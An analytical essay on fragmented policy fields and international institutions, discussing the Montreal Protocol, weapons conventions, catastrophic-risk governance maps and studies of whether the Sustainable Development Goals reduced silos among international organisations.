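People in the same policy field may be opponents. Paul Sabatier's 1988 paper *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* describes a policy subsystem as containing coalitions with different belief systems, and follows policy over a decade or more. A coalition can include officials, researchers and campaigners. Its members may adjust the details of their proposals when they learn something new, but rarely give up their basic beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) trace the framework, which Sabatier developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, partly to a feeling that political scientists did not take scientific and technical information seriously enough.

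Rival coalitions within a policy field can know each other's arguments thoroughly and still ignore neighboring fields.

Suppose researchers find that a common pesticide harms both farm workers and river fish. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, little may happen for years, and then policy may change abruptly when attention shifts and new agencies step in. They did observe rapid shifts in American pesticide policy. On Sabatier's account, each coalition would interpret the finding according to its existing beliefs, and policy would change gradually as people learned from the evidence. Haas would expect officials who were unsure where their interests lay to ask the scientists for advice. If the scientists agreed, their advice could then shape the new rules.

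The clearest disagreement is about how people respond to evidence against their beliefs. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermine their beliefs about causes, which he says distinguishes them from interest groups. Sabatier's framework suggests they would defend their main position and concede only details. Researchers could test this by comparing what experts recommend before and after such findings. The disagreement about speed is harder to settle, since a decade of slow learning can include one sudden change.

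These differences affect what it would take to join two fields. A crisis might be enough if the main obstacle is a lack of attention, and a shared body of research might be enough if the main obstacle is uncertainty. Neither would help much if the two fields contain coalitions with incompatible basic beliefs.

### Treaties with nobody in charge

Scholars of international cooperation used to study one treaty and its organisation at a time. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, objected that this approach treats each set of rules as separable from the rest. Their article introduced the idea of a regime complex.

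One example is the ownership of seeds and plant genes. For most of history, people treated these as a common resource, and anyone could take a few seeds and breed from them. During the twentieth century, governments came to regard the genes of wild plants as national property and let companies own improved varieties. They made these changes through at least five international institutions, which dealt with plant breeders' rights, food and agriculture, crop research, trade and biodiversity, rather than through a single negotiation.

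Trade officials negotiated patent rules in the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environment ministries dominated the talks that led to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The WTO and the convention have broadly the same member countries, but their rules partly conflict because divisions between ministries at home carried over into the treaties.

The conflict caused practical problems for an international network of crop research centres, which kept seed collections open to everyone. The biodiversity convention gave countries rights over their genetic resources, so the centres considered separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones. This was expensive and barely workable, because a modern crop variety can descend from dozens of strains. Governments took about ten years to resolve the problem with a treaty that created a shared pool for 35 food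 crops and 29 feed crops.

Some of the division was deliberate. Developing countries took their demands to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which was open to all states and where they had the most influence. The United States preferred the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents. Raustiala and Victor also describe "strategic inconsistency", in which countries write a rule that contradicts another treaty to force a new negotiation. Limited attention does not explain this behaviour. Governments may like overlapping institutions, since each gives them another chance to get what they want.

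The case does not show that broad negotiations work better than narrow ones. The specialised talks at the FAO moved quickly when the main parties agreed and stalled when they did not. Broad talks with a public deadline usually produced an agreement, but often one so vague that it postponed the dispute. Raustiala and Victor both developed and explored their ideas on this one case, which they call unusually intricate, so it illustrates those ideas more than it tests them.

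### When division is harmless

The strongest case for dividing up large problems comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which he imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts and joins these into larger ones, so when he is interrupted he loses only the piece he is working on.

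If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted by a call each time he adds a part, Tempus will finish about 4 in every 100,000 watches he starts (0.99 to the power of 1,000). Hora will finish nine out of ten of his pieces. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives roughly two thousand times, which is still enough to put him out of business.

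Elections, wars and recessions interrupt governments too. A law on air pollution might survive a change of government that would end a single plan for all 49 of Özbekhan's problems. But nobody designed policy fields to fit together the way Hora designed his pieces.

Dividing a system works best when most of the interaction happens inside the pieces. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside, with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out across the building.

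Simon concluded that each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow long-run changes in the building.

Suppose temperature differences between cubicles halve every hour and differences between rooms halve every fifty hours. After eight hours, less than 1% of the difference between cubicles remains, but about 90% of the difference between rooms does. After ten days, less than 4% of the original difference between rooms remains.

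Simon thought the boundaries between departments worked much like the walls, because most people in an organisation deal with only a few colleagues. An agency planning one year ahead can therefore treat neighbouring fields as fixed with few mistakes. An agency planning thirty years ahead has to account for changes in them, but it may need only summary figures, such as total emissions or total employment.

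Summaries are not enough when a detail in one field affects a detail in another. Simon noticed that a topical outline has no place for links between the subparts of different headings, so people tend to lose that information. Governments that divide their work like an outline may also lose track of these links. Simon mentioned consumption as an exception in the economy because it has strong links to most other sectors. AI could be a similar exception, as a technology that most industries use.

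*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a difficulty that the 1962 paper did not discuss. In a non-linear system, a small influence can have a large effect, for instance by pushing the system past a threshold. A weak link between two fields might therefore cause a disaster, and an agency that ignored it for being weak would be making a serious mistake.

Simon was unsure how common near-decomposability is. People may understand the world because so much of it has this structure, or they may notice only the parts that do. He thought the first was at least half of the explanation. Policy has a similar problem, because an agency that collects data only on its own subject will find few links to other subjects.

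### An illustration with 49 problems

The 49 problems on Özbekhan's list form 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 pairs. In a hypothetical example, if a government divided the problems into seven fields of seven, each field would contain 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, for a total of 147, or 12.5% of all pairs. The other 1,029 pairs would consist of problems in different fields.

If all links were equally strong, seven-eighths of the interaction would take place between fields. If links within a field are *r* times as strong as links between fields, the share of interaction within fields is 147*r* / (147*r* + 1,029), or *r* / (*r* + 7).

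| Strength of links within fields, compared with links between them (*r*) | Share of interaction within fields |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 133 | 95% |

If links within fields are ten times as strong as links between them, 41% of the interaction is still between fields, because there are seven times as many of the weaker links. A tenfold difference is therefore a weaker reason to divide the work than it sounds. If links within fields are fifty times as strong, only 12% of the interaction is between fields, and separate agencies could probably deal with most of the 49 problems quite well.

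The result also depends on which problems are grouped together. Sorting the problems into fields at random would keep 12.5% of the interaction within fields on average, however strong particular links were. Governments do not sort problems at random, but they often group them based on public attention, the chance of passing a law and the agencies they already have, none of which measures how strongly two problems affect each other.

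The share within fields can stay high even when one link between fields is dangerous. If *r* is 50 and a single link between two fields is as strong as the links within them, the share falls only from 87.7% to 87.2%. But trouble could spread along that link as easily as inside a field.

The harm from silos therefore depends on how strongly the problems in them affect one another, which usually nobody has measured. Citations and meeting attendance show how much contact people have, but not how much one problem affects another. Özbekhan's group in Geneva would have tried to map those effects. Without an estimate of them, people who disagree about whether a division is harmless or dangerous may simply be assuming different values of *r*.

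## What separate treaties and agencies achieved and what they left uncovered

The best-known success of a single-issue treaty is the protection of the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. UNEP held a conference on the problem in 1977, five years after Stockholm. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), governments opened negotiations in 1981 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention committed them to monitoring, research and sharing data, but did not require them to cut their use of any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits in September 1987.

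### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The protocol applied to a list of chemicals, so an official could look up whether a substance was covered. *Expanding the Watch*, from the World Meteorological Organization, describes the first list as mainly CFCs, halons (used against fires) and related compounds. Governments had to agree on what poor countries would pay, and they dealt with that through later deadlines and a fund. They did not first have to settle their quarrels over growth or population, as Özbekhan's World Forum might have had to.

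The limits were also easy to express as numbers. Each chemical has an ozone depletion potential (ODP), the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. To calculate a country's consumption, officials take production plus imports minus exports for each chemical, multiply by its ODP and add up the results. A hundred tonnes of a chemical with an ODP of 0.05 therefore count the same as 5 tonnes of CFC-11. The protocol set dates by which countries had to cut this total by fixed percentages from a baseline.

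Governments had fairly few CFC manufacturers to regulate, and some of those companies could expect to sell the substitutes. Trade in controlled chemicals is still lopsided. The list had grown to nearly 100 substances by 2024, when 52 parties reported exports and 167 reported imports.

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, give most of the credit to the protocol's enforcement mechanism and its restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. A government that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. A fund that helps poorer countries comply also contributed, and rich countries had paid nearly $5.1 billion into it by May 2023. Because there is only one treaty to study and several plausible causes, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

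The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* reports a 99% reduction in ozone-depleting substances, or roughly 1.8 million tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential. If countries keep complying with the Montreal Protocol, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the protocol to prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone, among people born between 1890 and 2100.

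The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and evidence that total ozone has increased outside the Antarctic is still limited. The effect is easier to see over the Antarctic. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) quotes a scientist's estimate that the 2025 ozone hole would have been more than a million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as they were 25 years earlier.

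Governments report their own figures under the treaty. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) records 2024 data from every party except Armenia and follows up eight possible breaches of that year's limits. Five countries resolved theirs by correcting their figures. Mozambique lowered its figure by 45%, to just under its limit, and Eritrea's revised total was four tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below the maximum. These corrections may be honest, but a treaty that relies on self-reporting needs a way to check. This one has a way, because exporters named the destination of 99% of their shipments by weight, and the secretariat sends the totals to the importing countries.

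### The replacement that warmed the climate

Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete it. HFCs fully met the ozone rules, but they are also powerful greenhouse gases. Tonne for tonne, the 22 most used HFCs warm the climate about 2,500 times as much as carbon dioxide on average. HFC emissions rose 18% between 2016 and 2020.

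In Simon's terms, the ozone problem was nearly decomposable except for one strong link to the climate. The ozone treaty gave industry a reason to switch to HFCs, while the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, counted them among the gases that rich countries were supposed to cut. This conflict lasted until October 2016, when the ozone treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added 18 HFCs to their own list of controlled substances. The Kigali Amendment requires HFC cuts of more than 80% over about thirty years. The secretariat estimates that full compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

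Even before Kigali, however, the Montreal Protocol had helped the climate, because CFCs and most of the other substances it phased out were strong greenhouse gases. The secretariat estimates that their decline will avoid 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by the middle of this century, and that ozone protection prevented emissions equivalent to 135 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2010. The temperature estimate assumes an extreme scenario without the treaty, in which emissions grew by 3 to 3.5% a year and doubled every 20 to 23 years. Assuming slower growth would reduce the estimated benefit. This estimate also uses a different date and baseline from the one for HFCs, so the two can't be subtracted. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that HFCs offset only part of the treaty's climate benefit.

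A broader institution might not have done better in 1987. There was no climate treaty then, and negotiators who insisted on a substitute harmless to both ozone and climate might have waited years for one while CFCs accumulated. Accepting HFCs at first was therefore reasonable. The nineteen years between Kyoto and Kigali are harder to defend, because governments had agreed in one forum that HFCs were a problem and were still encouraging their use in another.

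The specialised treaty was useful again when the correction came, because it already had experts on refrigerants, a reporting system and a fund, and its members could extend the list of controlled substances. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) finds that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026.

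Some countries are struggling to stay within their limits. Cabo Verde's limit for 2024 was 38,791 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or only about 16 tonnes of a typical HFC, and it reported nearly three times that limit. Mali reported almost four times its limit for 2025. The secretariat was still waiting for both to explain. A second allAfrica report puts the fund's needs for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, including work on the older chemicals.

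The narrow definition left another gap, which the headline figure of 99% does not show. The protocol does not count chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for making something else. Twenty parties reported using about 2.2 million tonnes of controlled substances this way in 2024. Negotiators assumed that very little feedstock would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that, according to the last full scientific assessment, emissions of HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs still used as feedstock were larger than expected.

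### Two weapons conventions of unequal strength

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject and banned the use of both in war. Governments later negotiated a separate convention for each. Both conventions ban any hostile use of the relevant science, so they also cover weapons not yet invented. The two are about equally specialised, but only the chemical convention has a substantial organisation to implement it.

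Rhodes and Kemp report that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had around 500 staff in 2019 and an annual budget of about €70 million. Its inspectors visit sites to verify what governments declare. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no inspectors. Negotiations on a verification system for it collapsed in the early 2000s. In December 2022, member states agreed to add a fourth post to the unit and to discuss verification again.

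The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical stockpiles in July 2023, with OPCW inspectors checking the work. But inspectors cannot make a determined government obey. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. No comparable inspection process exists for biological weapons, so if a government says it has none, other governments must take its word or rely on their spies.

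Part of the difference comes from the weapons themselves. An inspector can weigh a stock of nerve agent, but a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and may use the same equipment to make vaccines. Verification would be harder for biology even with 500 staff, and three or four people cannot seriously attempt it. They also have very little capacity to follow advances in biotechnology, so universities and scientific academies do some of that work informally.

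Specialisation alone therefore explains little of the Montreal Protocol's success. The biological convention is just as specialised but lacks the Protocol's measurable targets and reliable checks.

Rhodes and Kemp find that the neighbouring health agencies cooperate fairly well. The World Health Organization (WHO), the Food and Agriculture Organization and the world animal health organisation have separate mandates, but they run a joint early-warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people, and they send representatives to meetings of the biological convention.

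### A map of catastrophic risks

Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, examined how well international institutions covered catastrophic risks as a group. They counted a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least 10% of the world's population. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020) describes the position in 2019, and so does its 2024 reprint.

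The study covers eight hazards that could directly cause a catastrophe and two drivers that make societies more vulnerable. The drivers come from factors that researchers have linked to the collapse of earlier civilisations. For each hazard, the study diagrams the main treaties, agencies and networks as a regime complex, then assesses what they cover and what they miss. The diagrams include scientific networks, campaigners and companies as well as governments, because some dangers have little other governance. They are meant to be representative, not exhaustive.

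| Hazard or driver | Main coverage in 2019 | Main gaps in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | Voluntary principles, expert networks, campaigns against autonomous weapons | Binding international rules on catastrophic uses |
| Asteroid impact | Detection, monitoring and research on deflection | Preparation for an impact |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical warfare | Two weapons conventions and the health agencies | Verification for biological weapons; weak national health systems |
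| Climate change | UN climate treaties, a scientific panel and several funds | Tipping points, extreme warming, limits on extracting fossil fuels |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions under the biodiversity convention | Binding rules on research and use |
| Unknown risks | Scattered forecasting and disease surveillance | An established system for spotting new threats |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on arsenals, testing and proliferation | Preparation for the aftermath |
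| Super-volcanic eruption | Scientific networks and observatories | A global body with a mandate; common alert levels |
| Inequality (driver) | Exchange of tax information; a non-binding development goal | Direct rules on income or wealth |
| Ecological collapse (driver) | Treaties on ozone, biodiversity and hazardous chemicals | Nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water, airborne particles, and links between them |

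Governance was densest around nuclear war, climate change, and disease and chemical weapons. Dense governance was not necessarily effective. Climate change had more institutions than almost any other hazard, yet in 2019 the world was still heading for 2 to 4.9 °C of warming by 2100.

Treaties and agencies did not cover risks in proportion to their likelihood. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates of one super-volcanic eruption about every 17,000 years and one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand. The eruption is more than ten times as likely, but asteroids had a UN committee, a warning network and a planning group of space agencies. Some of the difference is reasonable, since engineers might deflect an asteroid but nobody can stop an eruption. That would justify spending less on preventing eruptions, but not leaving some volcanoes without adequate monitoring.

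Some gaps came from how a treaty defined its subject. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. A 1976 convention bans deliberately changing the environment as a weapon, but most proposals for solar geoengineering are civilian, so the convention would not cover them. Members of the biodiversity convention have called for restraint on geoengineering, but their decision is not binding and the United States has never joined the convention.

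Six or more agreements, on climate, air, biodiversity, rivers and regional seas, each define part of the problem of nitrogen pollution, which comes largely from fertiliser, and set some target for it. No treaty deals with it as a whole. Rhodes and Kemp think this has hindered progress and would prefer a single regime aimed at the sources of the pollution. Here the remedy for fragmentation would be a new specialised treaty, much like the one for ozone.

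The most serious gap, which several regimes share, is planning to feed people after a global harvest failure. A large asteroid, a super-volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could each block enough sunlight to cause one. Specialists in all three fields concentrate on preventing or predicting the event and leave the resulting hunger to general disaster agencies. The UN's main disaster framework, which runs from 2015 to 2030, was written with smaller natural hazards in mind. A plan for feeding people would be useful whatever the cause, but in 2019 no one was responsible for writing one.

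Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks across these regimes or to look out for new ones. UNEP was supposed to coordinate the environmental treaties but lacked the resources. Their proposals are fairly cautious. They want research on which policies would reduce several risks at once, better forecasting at the UN, and "tail risk treaties" that would tighten automatically when scientists detect warning signs of a catastrophe. They suggest a coordinating body for the whole UN only if work on one risk turns out to worsen another, as it did with HFCs.

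Rhodes and Kemp show where institutions were missing, but they do not show that fragmentation caused poor results. The response to climate change went badly despite a central treaty, while the response to ozone depletion went well under a narrow one. More institutions would also put a further burden on poor countries, which already struggle to send delegates to all the existing meetings.

### What the map recorded about AI

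Rhodes and Kemp limited their coverage of AI to three forms that could cause a catastrophe: cyberwarfare using AI, lethal autonomous weapons, and what they called high-level machine intelligence. They used that last term for a system about as capable as a human across many tasks, which could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or its goals went wrong.

Two minor instruments addressed cyberwarfare. One was the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to how existing law applies, which only NATO members had endorsed. The other was an agreement among six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia. An existing convention on inhumane conventional weapons could in principle have added a protocol on autonomous weapons, but the great powers showed little interest.

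They described the development of high-level machine intelligence as ungoverned except for voluntary efforts by companies and researchers. A 2017 survey of 45 such projects in 30 countries had found only 15 directly involved in safety research. Several UN agencies and standards bodies were already discussing AI, mostly in areas such as telecommunications or self-driving cars, but none had a mandate over the three catastrophic forms. This part of their account has become outdated fastest because governments have passed several AI laws since 2019.

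### Whether to treat catastrophic risks as one problem

The UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, compiled a list of 302 hazards, from floods to cyberattacks. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, asked experts which of these could escalate into a global catastrophe. Using 254 responses, a literature review and two rounds of consultation, they settled on ten. These include deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases, infrastructure failures and harmful algal blooms. They treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that could worsen many of the other hazards. The list of 302 seems not to have included AI hazards.

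Stauffer and colleagues argue that the worst hazards share features, such as rapid growth, effects across borders and the capacity to overwhelm emergency services. Governments could prepare for those features without knowing which disaster would come next. This is persuasive for hospitals, food stocks and communications, which would help in most emergencies. It is less persuasive for prevention. Algal blooms and nuclear war may both spread harm across borders, but the people who could stop one could do little to prevent the other.

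Officials who deal with these risks have mixed feelings about combining them. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, all of whom dealt with AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or non-profits.

Many people in both fields were sceptical of existing arrangements. An AI policy author was unsure what the response to an international AI crisis would be. A health expert predicted in late 2019 that governments would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened. Interviewees in both fields blamed short-term incentives and a lack of time, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Nathan and Hyams conclude that governing catastrophic risk is to some extent a single problem with common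 obstacles.

That is an inference, and several interviewees would probably resist the institutional version of it. One health security official said that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work", because agencies fight over territory. An AI policymaker found it hard to make general conversations meaningful. Another interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation" instead. A former civil servant, by contrast, hoped that within a few years he could tell a general he worked on such risks without sounding like a survivalist.

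The researchers found the sixteen people through contacts and recommendations, so this sample cannot represent officials in general, and not all of them worked directly on catastrophes. Their shared frustration is also weak evidence for creating a shared institution, because a body responsible for every catastrophic risk would face the same elections and the same busy lawmakers. A common vocabulary looks more promising. The health official said that a ministry asking its treasury for money for "preparedness" runs into trouble because the two have no agreed definition of the word.

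The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that funds work on these risks, takes a stronger view in its 2026 assessment. The concluding chapter, *A system under stress*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, describes international cooperation as fragmented and siloed, with one agency for forests, another for oceans and a third for emissions, and adds that funders often reproduce these divisions. It calls for three shifts: from fragmentation to connection, from eroding legitimacy to respect for international law, and from imbalance to a larger role for poorer countries. Better connections between agencies would not achieve the second or third shift, because both depend on powerful states giving something up.

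The foundation also commissioned the Cambridge mapping and supports campaigns to reform the UN, so the two assessments are not independent. The 2026 chapter is more a statement of priorities than a new survey of institutions.

Mineur and colleagues compare asteroid impacts with a collapse of the Atlantic ocean circulation that carries warm water north. They point out that governments have a coordinated international response for when the chance of an asteroid impact exceeds 1%, but no similar arrangement for a collapse of the circulation, which they consider far more likely. But the asteroid system is also specialised, and astronomers and space agencies mostly run it among themselves. The comparison is therefore a good argument for giving the ocean circulation its own warning system and response plan, but a weaker one for putting both dangers under the same institution.

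## Attempts to rejoin the separated fields

By the early 1980s many countries had an environment ministry, but other ministries still made most of the decisions that damaged the environment. In 1983 the United Nations set up a commission, chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, to study environment and development together. Its 1987 report popularised the term "sustainable development", which means meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. According to *Brundtland Report*, a short summary by the Swiss Federal Office for Spatial Development, the commission blamed global environmental problems mainly on poverty in the South and on unsustainable consumption and production in the North. An agency with power only over pollution could do little about these causes.

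The World Commission on Environment and Development, in *Our Common Future, Chapter 12*, credited environment agencies with cleaner technology and better monitoring. But these agencies dealt with the effects of policies that other ministries wrote, and they usually learned of a new tax, trade or energy measure long after the real decision had been made. The commission wanted to make every ministry responsible for its own budget's effects on soils, forests and water, rather than create a larger environment ministry. It also wanted governments to consider ecology and economics "on the same agendas and in the same national and international institutions".

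The UN had helped spread the division. A government official told the commission's hearing in Jakarta in 1985 that the World Health Organization corresponded with the health ministry, UNESCO with the education ministry, and the Food and Agriculture Organization with the agriculture ministry. Member countries and national bodies had asked for these points of contact. The official thought the fragmentation had begun without bad intentions but was getting worse.

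Changing every ministry's mandate would still leave conflicts between goals. An energy minister who must protect rivers and increase the electricity supply has to decide which comes first, and voters will notice a power cut sooner than damage to a river.

### Separate treaties from one summit

The Rio summit of June 1992 had both environment and development in its official title. Governments there adopted Agenda 21, a long, non-binding programme that covered poverty, health, farming, toxic waste and much else. The binding agreements were narrower. Governments had negotiated one convention on climate change and another on biological diversity in separate talks before the summit, and opened both for signature at Rio. They also agreed to negotiate a third, on desertification, which they finished in 1994. Each convention has its own secretariat and its own meetings of member countries.

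A forest falls under all three conventions, since it stores carbon, shelters species and holds soil in place. If a government replaced mixed woodland with a plantation of one kind of fast-growing tree, the land might eventually store more carbon but lose most of its species. Officials who report to only one convention could miss one of these effects.

Separate talks were probably necessary to get any binding treaties. Governments could not agree on a forest convention at Rio and settled for a statement of principles. A single treaty on everything in Agenda 21 would have involved every dispute at once.

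The UN created a Commission on Sustainable Development to follow up the summit as a whole and bring environment and development together. According to Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit (2022) in *Global Governance*, the commission could not attract ministers responsible for the economy or social policy, its agenda was rigidly divided by sector, and it had little power to review what countries did. After another summit in 2012, governments replaced it with a High-level Political Forum, which had a broader mandate but again limited resources.

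### The Sustainable Development Goals

In 2015 the UN's members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, covering subjects such as hunger, schooling, cities, climate and the oceans. They called the goals "integrated and indivisible" and included a target to make policies more coherent. In Utrecht University's *SDGs have strengthened silos in network of international organisations*, Maya Bogers, a researcher on global governance, gives an example of how work on one goal can create problems for another. New clinics in remote areas improve access to health care but also produce medical waste, which may end up in a local landfill if nobody has planned for it.

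The Sustainable Development Goals are the best-measured attempt to rejoin separate policy fields, because researchers could compare the same organisations before and after the goals' launch in 2015. In *The impact of the Sustainable Development Goals on a network*, Bogers, Biermann and colleagues (2022) used a web crawler, a program that goes through websites and records their contents, to collect more than 1.5 million hyperlinks between the sites of 276 international organisations. The links were from 2012 to 2019, four years on each side of the launch.

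Researchers measure silos by sorting the organisations by issue and comparing the links within each group with the links between groups. The share of links within groups means little without a baseline. If 276 organisations formed 17 equal groups, one for each goal, and linked to each other at random, about 6% of links would stay within a group. With only three groups, for the social, economic and environmental dimensions of development, the figure would be 33%. A network with 40% of its links inside groups would therefore be strongly siloed by goal but only slightly siloed by dimension. Bogers and colleagues examined both divisions with a more elaborate network model.

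They found that fragmentation had increased after the 17 goals came into effect. Silos had strengthened around the goals and around the three dimensions. An organisation working on poverty, for instance, had become more likely to link to others working on poverty than to those working on climate change. Fane, in *In the spotlight*, adds that social organisations were the most closed to other fields. Environmental organisations were the most open, but had become less so.

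Silos weakened inside the UN system. Siloing was stronger outside the UN and among regional organisations, according to the highlights of *The impact of the Sustainable Development Goals on a network*.

### What a hyperlink shows

Digital Watch's *Online interlinkages in International Geneva* is part of a project that counts web links between Geneva-based organisations. It defends this method by arguing that people usually cite sources they work with or trust. Links are also public and dated, and a crawler can collect millions of them without relying on people's memories of whom they met. This makes links better evidence of silos than the general complaints officials have made since at least 1985.

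But two agencies can run a joint programme for years and hardly link to each other, and a link can be a formality. A single decision to put a partner's logo at the foot of every page adds thousands of links, unless the researchers remove duplicates. The 1.5 million links average about 20 from each organisation to each of the others over the whole period, so a few repeated logos could distort the total. Redesigning a website could also change the count without any change in how people work.

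Silos can strengthen on this kind of measure even while contact between fields grows. Suppose a health agency has 40 links to other health bodies and 60 to organizations outside its field, and four years later it has 70 and 80. The share within its field has risen from 40% to 47%, even though it has 20 more outside links. Whether that is worse depends on whether the agency needed a certain amount or a certain proportion of outside contact. Bogers says that silos are not inherently bad and that links are only one way to measure them.

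### Whether the goals caused the change

The study compares organisations before and after 2015, but it has no comparison group because the goals became available to all of them on the same date. If silos had been strengthening steadily since 2012, the later years would look worse than the earlier ones even if the goals had no effect. Other events after 2015 could also have played a part, including the election of an American president who was hostile to many international organisations. Silos might also have strengthened even more without the goals.

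The goals could plausibly have caused the change. Each of the 17 goals gives organisations a heading under which to find allies, so those working on goal 3 may have found each other that way. *The SDGs as integrating force in global governance* (2023) reports that some organisations adopt only the goals that suit their own agenda, and that a substantial group has not taken up the goals at all. Using the goals could well have brought the first group closer to its neighbours, but it cannot explain any such change in the second.

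The exception inside the UN is some evidence that the goals helped. UN agencies went through the same elections and economic shocks as other organisations, but they had more responsibility for the goals, and their silos weakened. Still, the UN differs in other ways. Its agencies already had a common coordinating system and were going through reforms of their own. Biermann and colleagues found that many changes in global governance since 2015 continued older reforms and were not effects of the goals, and that the UN had begun to align its work with the goals before adopting them. This makes it harder to judge the goals' effect on the UN by comparing it before and after adoption.

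The safest conclusion is that the goals were too weak to outweigh whatever kept organisations in their own fields. The hyperlinks do not show that the goals increased the separation.

### What organisations wrote, and who did the counting

Organisations might take up each other's concerns without linking to each other's websites, for example when a food agency hires its own climate specialists. *Sustainable Development Goals fail to advance policy integration* (2022) therefore looks at what 159 international organisations wrote on their websites. Most referred to the goals more often over time, but this did not increase their attention to integrating environmental, social and economic policy.

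This result is more damaging than it may seem. Writing about a connection between two problems is much easier than reorganising a budget around it, so one would expect the words to change first. The test is also closer to the causal question, because it measures whether organisations that used the goals became more integrated, rather than only comparing two periods. Even so, website texts leave out internal work, and an organisation may connect two subjects without using any of the words the researchers looked for.

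Integration seems to be growing around some subjects. In *Climate change framings and linkages across international organizations*, Shyrokykh and Dellmuth (2025) note that organisations are connecting climate change with a wider range of issues, and ask why some of these connections spread more than others. A connection can spread even while the organisations making it still deal mainly with their usual partners.

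The goals also created a more practical reason to cooperate. Governments needed statistics for 231 indicators, and the UN made international organisations the "custodians" responsible for collecting that data. *International organisations as 'custodians' of the sustainable development goals* (van Driel, Biermann and colleagues, 2022) covers 44 of these agencies and compares the most and least fragmented arrangements. According to Utrecht University's *New objectives, new collaborations*, the World Health Organization has a leading role in the health indicators, while nine organisations share eleven indicators for inequality.

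Van Driel and colleagues interviewed the agencies and distinguished between sharing knowledge, solving problems together and promoting results together. The health agencies cooperated more, and in more of these ways, than the inequality agencies, which mostly just shared knowledge. The researchers conclude that fragmentation makes coordination harder and suggest giving someone, perhaps a UN chief statistician, the job of arranging it where it does not happen naturally.

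Two goals are a small sample, and they differ in more than the number of agencies. Health statisticians have worked together for generations. The inequality goal covers income growth, the cost of sending money home and poor countries' votes in financial institutions, which are less closely related. Those nine organisations had little more than one indicator each, so they may also have had less to coordinate. A chief statistician could get them to meet, but it is less clear what they would need to do together.

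Wider reviews also found that the goals changed language more than they changed institutions. Biermann and colleagues read 142 articles and papers for their chapter and concluded that the High-level Political Forum had failed to provide leadership or make UN policy more coherent. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, a review of more than 3,000 studies published up to April 2021 found "only limited transformative political impact" and few cases of new laws or redirected money. Frank Biermann of Utrecht University is an author of the hyperlink study, the custodian study and the chapter on the forum, so their conclusions partly reflect one group's choice of questions. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, less than halfway to the 2030 deadline.

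### Polycrisis

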